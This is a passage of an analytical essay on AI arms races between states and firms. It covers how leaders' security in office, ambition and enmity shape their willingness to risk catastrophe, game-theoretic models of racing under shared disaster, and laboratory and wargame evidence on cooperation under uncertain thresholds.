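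Fear of a coup is a more serious complication, because a leader who expects to die on losing power loses less in a general disaster. If a ruler thinks that enemies at home may overthrow and kill him whatever happens in the race, racing becomes his better option once he puts the chance of that above 55%. If he believes instead that winning would remove the danger, perhaps by giving him surveillance that plotters could not evade, the threshold falls to 10%. Such a ruler may value his life as much as anyone does, but he accepts a 10% risk of killing everyone because he sees the race as his best chance of staying alive.

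Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that if a leader already faces a high threat of punishment at home, losing a war adds little to it, while winning might remove it. This is because punishment can only be so severe. Goemans restates the argument in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Weeks's later book on dictators and war.

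Goemans counts 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 38% of them lost it by irregular means, such as a coup, and roughly three-quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death, compared with a tenth of those who left by regular means. Exile was by far the most common of these fates, and only about 2% died. A ruler who expects exile and thinks it half as bad as death would race to prevent overthrow only if he thought its chance was above 20%, which a ruler with restless generals could easily believe.

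Goemans's historical example is weaker than the logic. He argues that General Galtieri invaded the Falklands partly because he feared that the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, would have him overthrown. Weeks replies that Galtieri went to prison only after democracy returned, and for having invaded. Weeks also found no evidence that Galtieri thought the invasion was hopeless. Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, thinks the junta could reasonably have expected Britain to accept the loss of the islands. If so, the invasion looked like a fairly good bet, and a leader with no fear for his life might have made it too.

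Dictators may have fewer safe ways to leave power than they once did. Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) argues that international prosecution has made exile dangerous for leaders who presided over mass atrocities, so some now cling to power. In the past, such leaders fled abroad about as often as others did. Anyone trying to guess which ruler would risk everything on AI should probably consider whether that ruler would have somewhere safe to go after leaving office.

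### What each mechanism predicts

In the same roundtable, Goemans objects that the factors in Weeks's theory all vary with regime type, so a case study cannot show which of them led to war. AI accidents could help separate their effects, because the six mechanisms no longer all predict the same outcome.

**Escape from punishment** predicts that secure leaders will take more risks than removable ones if they expect a survivable accident, but no difference if they expect one that kills everyone. Both predictions assume that the domestic audience wants caution, and it may not. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves*, a study of crises between 1919 and 2001, starts from the observation that domestic audiences prefer hawkish politicians when they face a foreign threat. Alexander Downes gives an extreme case in the roundtable by Reiter and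 colleagues. In imperial Japan, the army could bring down a civilian government by withdrawing its minister, so a prime minister who opposed the use of force could lose his office.

An audience like that can reverse the prediction. Suppose voters would forgive a leader who raced and lost but punish one who agreed to hold back, and the punishment makes restraint worth −6 to a removable leader. That leader will prefer the race, worth −5.5, even though it might kill everyone. Restraint is worth −0.75 to a secure leader, so the dictator holds back.

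**Personal protection** predicts more risk-taking if the accident is survivable and money or a bunker can shield the leader from the harm, as in a long power cut. It predicts no extra risk-taking if everyone would die, unless the leader wrongly believes the bunker would work. This mechanism should also separate dictators from elected leaders less sharply than the others do, because presidents of rich democracies have bunkers too, probably better ones than most dictators have.

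If **ambition** is what makes personalist leaders dangerous, they should race harder whichever kind of accident they expect, because a larger prize offsets any loss. Of the ways Weeks's personalist leaders differ from others in what they want, only ambition still matters when everyone would die. But the prize has to be very large. In the example, the leader had to value it more than a fifth as much as survival, and a politician who merely likes winning may not.

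The study of hawks and doves adds a reason to watch secure leaders in particular. Hawkish leaders were more likely than dovish ones to start crises, but the difference shrank as their risk of losing office rose. If ambition works like hawkishness, it will affect a leader's decisions most when nobody can remove that leader. For survivable accidents, ambition and security in office would then reinforce each other, while an ambitious leader whom voters can remove might race no faster than a modest one.

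**Belief in force** predicts no difference between former rebels and other leaders for accidents of either kind, because rushing an AI project involves no force. If former rebels did prove careless with dangerous technology, a general liking for risk would explain it better.

**Silenced advice** predicts more racing whether or not the accident is survivable, but it matters most when the accident would kill everyone. In the example, a secure leader risking a survivable accident races whether officials put the risk at 10% or 2%, so honest advice would not change the decision. If the accident would kill everyone, the same leader races at 2% but holds back at 10%.

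Weeks set this problem aside in the original article, but in the roundtable lists inaccurate estimates of the chance of victory among the factors that make war more likely and vary by type of regime. Goemans likewise suggests that contrary information may never reach a ruler surrounded by flatterers. Egypt in 1967 is a partial example. According to Downes, Egypt's intelligence agencies were so busy spying on President Nasser and his allies that they learned little about Israel's army, and Egyptian officers deceived Nasser about how ready their own forces were. The example is only partial because the cause was more a power struggle between Nasser and his military chief than fear of Nasser.

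Officials who want to flatter a ruler will play down the danger of AI if the ruler is keen to race, but they might exaggerate it if the ruler already fears the technology. The prediction of more racing therefore applies to rulers who already wanted to race.

**Fear of the rival** should increase racing for both kinds of accident and under any type of government. The calculations above compared racing with restraint by both sides, but a leader who expects the rival to race anyway can't get the 0 from mutual restraint. Rendall and colleagues think such officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable. The type of regime could still have a small effect, since Weeks expects military officers to see more threats than civilians do. But if fear of the rival is the main cause of racing, a leader's beliefs about the rival should predict racing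 much better than whether anyone can remove that leader from office.

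## What formal models say about races with a shared disaster

Two leaders who both think a race is a bad bet may still race, because neither controls the other's project. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Researchers who apply it to AI disagree about whether the prospect of a bigger disaster makes anyone less willing to race.

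### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that many later researchers extend or dispute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could work without precautions. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level.

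In the model, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e is their enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the most capable team is 0.2 ahead of the next. If the leader picks a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth just under s − 0.2, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the runner-up won't try as long as s is no more than 0.2/e. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to try. With an enmity of 1, that level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5 the chance is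 60%, and at 0.2 or below it is zero.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale for capability, so only the direction of the change is informative.

In this first model, a worse disaster makes the racers more careful. The model has no separate number for the size of the disaster, but size affects the risk through enmity. If the gap between winning and disaster doubles while a rival's victory stays as bad as before, enmity halves. In the example, that lowers the risk from 80% to 60%.

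The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about where they stand in the race. Teams that discover they are level cut their safety precautions to almost nothing, since any precaution could lose them the race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found an opposing effect, in which states that discover they are far apart compete less. In their model, it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

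### Laggards who gamble

In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would use a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, two states start with limited knowledge and may learn more in each period. At any point, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both states. Because e is below 1, disaster is always worse than defeat.

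A simplified case shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it uses its best AI version now, it has a 30% chance of victory, a 20% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that nothing happens and it loses anyway. Victory is worth 0, disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth the negative of the state's enmity. With an enmity of 0.6, gambling is worth −0.5 and waiting −0.6, so the state gambles. With an enmity of 0.3, gambling is worth −0.35 and waiting −0.3, so it waits. In general, the state gambles if the risk of disaster is smaller than its enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends in either victory or disaster.

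*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a close race can be safer than an uneven one, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and so takes a smaller risk. But this holds only if enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance. A laggard that has little hope of winning, or that could accept defeat, does not gamble, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous. A leader facing a reckless laggard may also hurry, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

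The second surprise is that safer technology can raise the total risk. In one of the paper's examples, where enmity is 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version of the technology while its knowledge is still incomplete if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both states use theirs at every stage. So a safety improvement that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the total risk, because both states are already using their most powerful versions at every stage.

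Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity never lowers the risk, while other changes can raise or lower it depending on circumstances. Enmity is one way such a model could represent a leader's character. A ruler who expects a rival's victory to end his rule has more enmity, in this sense, than a prime minister who expects to retire.

### The argument that a shared loss cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, argues that a bigger disaster deters nobody. Two states can each deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, I, and wins a prize, V, if the system is safe, which has a probability of π. If the system isn't safe, each state loses D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

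Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so a state comparing them can ignore that loss and will prefer to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose the prize is 10, the investment is 1, the chance of disaster is 10% and a disaster costs 100. Going first is worth 9 − 10 − 1 = −2, and coming second is worth −10. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, going first is worth −92 and coming second is worth −100. Going first is better by 8 in both cases.

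Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which states deploy at an expected loss. In this example, a state wants to go first if the prize is above 1.1, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 12.2. If the loss from a disaster rises to 200, the first threshold stays at 1.1 and the second rises to 23.3, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race by itself. It might convince leaders that a disaster would do more damage than they had thought, but the amount of damage doesn't affect the choice to go first. Tan proposes two remedies that would affect that choice. One is a deposit that a state or company forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. To match what is best for both players together, the deposit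 would have to be worth twice the damage from the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it.

Bova and colleagues also find that a pledge to give away part of the winnings makes racers more careful, because it lowers enmity. But both proposals suit companies better than ambitious rulers, because companies compete for money, which is easier to share than the supremacy those rulers want.

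The cost of disaster cancels out because both payoffs assume that somebody deploys now, so the state chooses only whether to be first or second. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, its payoff would be 0, and the cost of disaster would affect the choice. Tan makes this point about nuclear war, where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. In the example, a state in that position would act only for a prize above 12.2, and this threshold would rise with D.

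Tan assumes that safety research makes a system safer over time, so if one state holds back and its rival deploys even slightly later, the risk should be a little lower. The model also leaves out this benefit, because it compares first place with second place at a single moment.

Tan replies to the first objection that once a race is under way, a state has to take its rival's racing as given. He contrasts this with a RAND Corporation report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025), who examine the choice before the race begins. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. By Tan's account, they find that restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

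### The argument that a large enough loss deters

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, also finds that a large enough loss can stop a race. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but it would not cause a catastrophe if it did. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W if there is no catastrophe, and both states lose C if there is one.

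The paper first examines a setting in which capability largely decides the race. If the states are equally capable and defeat is worth nothing, racing against a state that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The racer gains 32 percentage points but accepts a 12% chance of catastrophe (15% of 82%).

The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, which is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for two evenly matched states, and for a pair in which one state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

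| World | What the states do | Evenly matched | One well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

These thresholds are low. A government that thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good would pause even against an equally capable rival that kept racing. The thresholds fall further if states are less sure that they can build superintelligence, or if losing the race is less terrible. With twice as much uncertainty, evenly matched states reach Safe Harmony when they consider disaster 2.2 times as bad as victory is good.

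The Subversion world resembles the case of the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. The state in front can be careful because it has a good chance of winning without hurrying, while the state behind has to take risks to have much chance of winning. In both models, a state's position in the race can matter as much as its leader's temperament.

### Added risk decides

The earlier example of two evenly matched states, with a prize of 10 and a 10% chance of disaster if both race, can produce both Tan's result and Roussel's with one more assumption. If only one state races, the chance of disaster is 8%, and that state is sure to win if there is no disaster. As before, the loser gets 0, and so does each state if both hold back.

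| Cost of disaster | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Racing 1.2, holding back 0 | Racing −5.5, holding back −8 | Both race |
| 200 | Racing −6.8, holding back 0 | Racing −15.5, holding back −16 | Both race, or both hold back |
| 300 | Racing −14.8, holding back 0 | Racing −25.5, holding back −24 | Both hold back |

If the disaster causes a loss of 100, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. At 200, each state wants to do whatever the other does. At 300, holding back is always better. The results change at losses of 115 and 225.

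The second threshold depends on added risk, which is how much one state's racing raises the chance of disaster, given what its rival does. A state that joins a race already under way gains a prize worth 4.5 on average and adds 2 percentage points of risk. Joining is worthwhile only if 2% of the loss from a disaster is less than 4.5, so the loss must be below 225. The threshold would be 450 if joining added 1 point of risk, and 4,500 if it added a tenth of a point.

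If a lone racer is exactly as dangerous as two, joining the race adds no risk, so the threshold disappears and racing is the best reply to a racing rival however terrible the disaster would be. This is Tan's result. But a state whose rival is holding back would create the whole 10% risk by racing, so it would do better to hold back too if the loss from a disaster were above 90. The cancellation argument therefore shows that fear of a shared disaster may fail to stop a race that has begun, but it doesn't rule out that fear keeping one from starting.

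In Roussel and colleagues' model, when two states are evenly matched, the risk of disaster is about 12% if one races and 15% if both do. A state that stops while its rival races therefore lowers the risk by less than 3 percentage points. This is why a disaster would have to be much more harmful to make a state pause while its rival races than to keep a mutual pause going.

Nobody has measured how much risk a second project adds in real AI development, and the amount could plausibly be small or large. If the danger comes mainly from the first superintelligent system, and the leading project would build it just as hastily without a competitor, then a second project adds little. If the leading project hurries because someone is close behind, the second project may be responsible for most of the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team whose lead is at least as large as its rivals'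 enmity takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

A leader may also believe that the added risk is negative, meaning that racing makes disaster less likely. Tan describes leaders who believe that their own project is safer than their rival's. Suppose a president thinks that the country's own system would carry a 6% risk of disaster and the rival's would carry 12%. If the president holds back, the risk is 12%. If both race with equal chances of winning, it is 9%. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger the president's reason to race. Both leaders could believe their own project is safer, but at most one could be right. A leader who thought the rival's project was safer would instead have more reason to hold back as the potential disaster got worse.

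### Watching what the rival does

These models treat deployment, or the whole race, as a decision each side makes once or a few times. In reality, governments and companies can repeatedly speed up or slow down over many years, and react when a rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, and suggests in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

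In this model, safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm's top speed of AI development. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. "Racing" means always developing at full speed, and "pacing" means staying level with safety research.

The authors summarise the danger of racing as one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

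Lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

Upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast a rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms race. If it is between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last but constant racing can't.

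The middle range is much like the Trust world. In one of the paper's examples, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival races on, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. A difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

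In this model, faster safety research favours pacing because a firm gives up less by waiting for it. This is compatible with the finding that safer technology can lead to more risk-taking, which concerns a different kind of progress. When a given system becomes less dangerous, a firm has less reason to avoid using it. Across the models, firms and states are more willing to race when the danger is lower.

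A firm can respond only to what it can see, so if firms deploy what they build only after a delay, a rival can secretly build up a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, provided the danger has an upper limit that is not too high. Regardless of the delay, pacing cannot last below the lower risk cutoff and can last above the upper one.

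Learning that a rival is equally capable can make both sides cut corners on safety, but seeing that a rival has slowed down gives each side a reason to slow down too. An inspection agreement would probably reveal both how capable a rival is and whether it has slowed down, so its effect on safety could depend on which of these had worried the governments more.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, treats the decision to stop as permanent. It shows that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the point where the next step forward would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster that step creates. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

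In an extension of the model, each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that would never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, two sensible firms will race until disaster strikes. With moderate suspicion, they may stop at once or never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

If the same reasoning applies to governments, a leader's reputation could be as dangerous as the leader's real intentions. If other governments concluded from a dictator's wars that he never backs down, they might keep racing even when he privately feared AI and was willing to stop. Evidence about belligerent leaders would then help predict an AI race because it influences their rivals, whether or not belligerence carries over to AI.

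### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Racers go too fast both because they want the prize and because they ignore the harm they might do to others. Gan separates these two reasons in a model of three AI companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

With all three companies racing, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets one pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint profits, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. The starting figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the incentives work and do not predict dates.

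To find out why the companies hurry, Gan asks how much a one-month delay would have to improve safety before a company would accept it. Under the common rule, the companies together accept the delay if it lowers the accumulated danger by 0.25%, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only the third of the harm that would fall on itself, so it requires a reduction of 0.75%. If arriving early also improves its chance of becoming the market leader, it requires 8.3%. Most of the difference between 0.25% and 8.3% comes from the competition to become the market leader.

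The contest's share of the danger depends on how one calculates it. If only the contest disappears, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest continues but each company counts all the harm its own research might do, the chance falls to 33%. Removing either the contest or the companies' disregard for some of that harm helps a great deal because each strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%.

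If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. In this model, one company's racing therefore adds a lot of risk, but the companies race anyway because the prize is worth the risk to them.

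Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI or remove their reasons for hurrying, and in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if it led every company to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, they would use some of the extra safety to go faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If they gave safety the same 25% but kept to a common pace, the chance would be 4%.

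One important limit of the model is that each company picks one pace and can't change it, even when a rival pulls ahead. Another is that the calibration stops working if the whole period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, because no plausible strength of competition would then lead the companies to choose the pace that Gan assumes.

More competitors generally make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) finds that above a critical number, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches its goal. But competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that a firm may delay a launch to learn from its rivals' experiments. A government that is unsure whether a system is safe might likewise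 prefer to let another country try it first, if it expects any accident to stay within that country.

### One decision-maker for each country

Nearly all of these models treat a state or company as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, noting that an American governing party also competes at home to stay in power, which can lead to short-term choices that are bad for the country. The models contain no voters, generals or advisers, so regime type can affect the result only by changing the numbers that the single decision-maker uses.

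The table applies such changes to the earlier example. It shows how bad a disaster would have to be for a leader to hold back, first if the rival also holds back and then even if the rival races. Each row after the first changes one thing about the leader.

| Leader | Holds back if the rival does | Holds back even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Above 115 | Above 225 |
| Values the prize at 30 instead of 10 | Above 345 | Above 675 |
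| Counts a rival's victory as a loss of 5 | Above 115 | Above 343 |
| Believes every risk is a fifth of its real size | Above 615 | Above 1,225 |
| Would pay a political price of 6 for holding back | Above 190 | Above 501 |

Ambition and false reassurance raise both thresholds. Enmity raises only the second threshold, so a leader who hates or fears the rival can still keep to a mutual pause but finds it harder to leave a race that has started. A hawkish public also raises both thresholds, mainly for leaders it can remove. Security in office affects how much a leader loses in a survivable accident, but it changes neither threshold.

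The two leaders may differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Suppose one rates the harm at 100 and the other rates it at 200. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would keep to a pause if the first did, but does slightly better by racing once the first has started, so both race. If the second leader rated the harm at 300, he would hold back and leave the first to race alone, with an 8% chance of disaster for both countries.

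## What laboratory experiments and simulation games show

In the formal models, leaders work out the odds and then choose the best response. Real people often do neither, so researchers have had volunteers play simplified races for small sums of money and asked officials to role-play AI crises.

### A race that could hurt only its winner

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closest to recreating an AI race in a laboratory. They recruited volunteers online, paired them, and told each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned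 2 each. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Unsafe development risked a setback, in which the winner lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had developed unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

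The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, if both players kept to one kind of development throughout. The last column gives the share of the volunteers' choices that were unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices |
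|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 56% |

In the 10% version, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. In the 90% version, two safe players earn more than eight times as much as two unsafe ones, yet the volunteers were nearly as reckless as in the 10% version. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. One reason may be that a tiny lead was enough to win. Even in the 90% version, a player who was unsafe once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback.

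The gap between the 10% version and the other two is hard to interpret. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

Before the race, players chose one of six gambles, from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, as a measure of their taste for risk. Their choice did not predict unsafe play. The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions, so this result is fairly informative. Judging by the standard errors, the boldest gamblers' odds of choosing unsafe development could have been about 30% higher than the most cautious players', but probably not much higher.

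The rival's previous move was a better predictor. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high in a simple version of the analysis (a coefficient of 0.86) and 1.8 times as high in the fullest version (0.61). However, the researchers had not planned this analysis. In the model they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high (0.28), and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the larger effect may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

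The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simple analysis, being a step ahead went with slightly more unsafe play (0.11), but the effect was not significant. In the fuller analyses, being a step ahead went with less unsafe play after a round in which both players had been safe (−0.24 or −0.30), but only the second figure is significant, and only barely. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. These results give at best partial support to some formal models in which players who fall behind become reckless.

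The experiment's main limitation for accidents that harm everyone is that a setback could not hurt the loser of the race. If one setback ruined both players, a safe player facing an always-unsafe rival in the 90% version would expect to keep about half a unit instead of 5, while a player who matched the rival would still expect 7. Holding back alone would look even worse, as in Tan's argument that a shared loss cancels out. But players would also have more reason to settle on safety together, since either could ruin the other. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

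### Groups that lose together

Researchers have studied shared losses mostly with climate change in mind. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group. Five out of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one out of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

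Each student's fair share of the target was €20. At a 10% risk, a student who paid nothing faced an expected loss of only €4, so refusing to pay made sense. At 90%, the expected loss was €36 and paying was clearly worthwhile, but half the groups still failed. A ruler who sees a 10% chance of a survivable accident is in much the same position as the students in the 10% groups, who never reached the target. If the accident would kill everyone, the same 10% chance could matter far more.

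Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked which kind of uncertainty makes groups fail. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pot, the first ten at €0.10 and the rest at €1. Every chip in the pot paid each member €0.05, and if the pot held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge of how many chips they would buy.

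Other versions randomized the loss (from €10 to €20), the number of chips needed (from 100 to 200), or both. A spinning wheel on the computer set the random values after everyone had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
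| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold set higher targets than those who did, but gave about half as much. Roughly four in five of them gave less than they had pledged. Among students who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Two of their groups still failed, each because one member gave far less than promised.

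The difference comes from what one more chip achieves. If the threshold is 150 and everyone is giving 15, a student who holds back five €1 chips saves less than €5 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the small bonus, and €2 to the group as a whole. Since the chip costs €1, each student does better by holding back, even though everyone would go home with €30 if they all bought every chip and only €16 if nobody bought any. Racers in the formal models of AI races face the same problem when each adds only a little risk.

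Cooperation collapsed even though Barrett and Dannenberg's students guessed the danger threshold about right on average. In contrast, *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes older experiments in which people shared a resource of unknown size, and tended to overestimate it and take too much when they were less sure how big it was. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the students' aversion to risk made no difference. The situation predicted behaviour better than temperament did, as in the AI race experiment.

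In theory, players should cooperate while the range of possible thresholds is narrow and stop once it passes a certain width. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour did change sharply around that width. With the payoffs of their first game, cooperation should hold only if the range is no wider than about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Climate Central, a climate news organisation, reports that Barrett thinks uncertainty about the climate's own threshold will never shrink enough to change countries' incentives.

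These students knew the odds, but some players in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, an earlier version of the 2015 paper, did not know how likely the different thresholds were. Uncertainty did the most damage in that case, while every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Groups did better if members showed early on that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

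### A danger with no agreed threshold

Leaders deciding about AI are in the worst of these positions. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its builders can lose control of it, experts give very different odds, and some doubt the danger exists. If leaders behave like the students, they could endorse an ambitious common goal and then each do less than they promised.

The students cooperated just as well when they didn't know how large the loss would be. Persuading leaders that an AI disaster would be worse than they think may therefore achieve less than getting them to agree on which capabilities would make one likely. An agreed test for those capabilities would give governments something closer to a known threshold.

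But cooperation can survive an unknown threshold if the stakes are high enough or there are few players. In the ten-player game, where the loss was €15, a loss above €95 would make each chip worth buying, provided the others bought theirs. With two players and a threshold somewhere between 20 and 40 chips, a loss above €19 would be enough. A race between two states with human survival at stake looks more like the two-player game. Doubt about whether the danger is real makes cooperation harder. If each of the two players thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that any threshold existed, the loss would have to exceed €190.

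### Officials and experts in imagined races

Role-playing games are less controlled than laboratory experiments but offer more realistic choices. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run over four years, in which players explore possible AI futures. They concluded that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align.

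These conclusions rest on the impressions of the people who ran the games, whose expectations may have influenced both the play and their memory of it. Games also reward boldness in a way that government doesn't, because a player who deploys a dangerous system gets to see what happens next without having to live with the consequences.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Players typically spend two hours as the American president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

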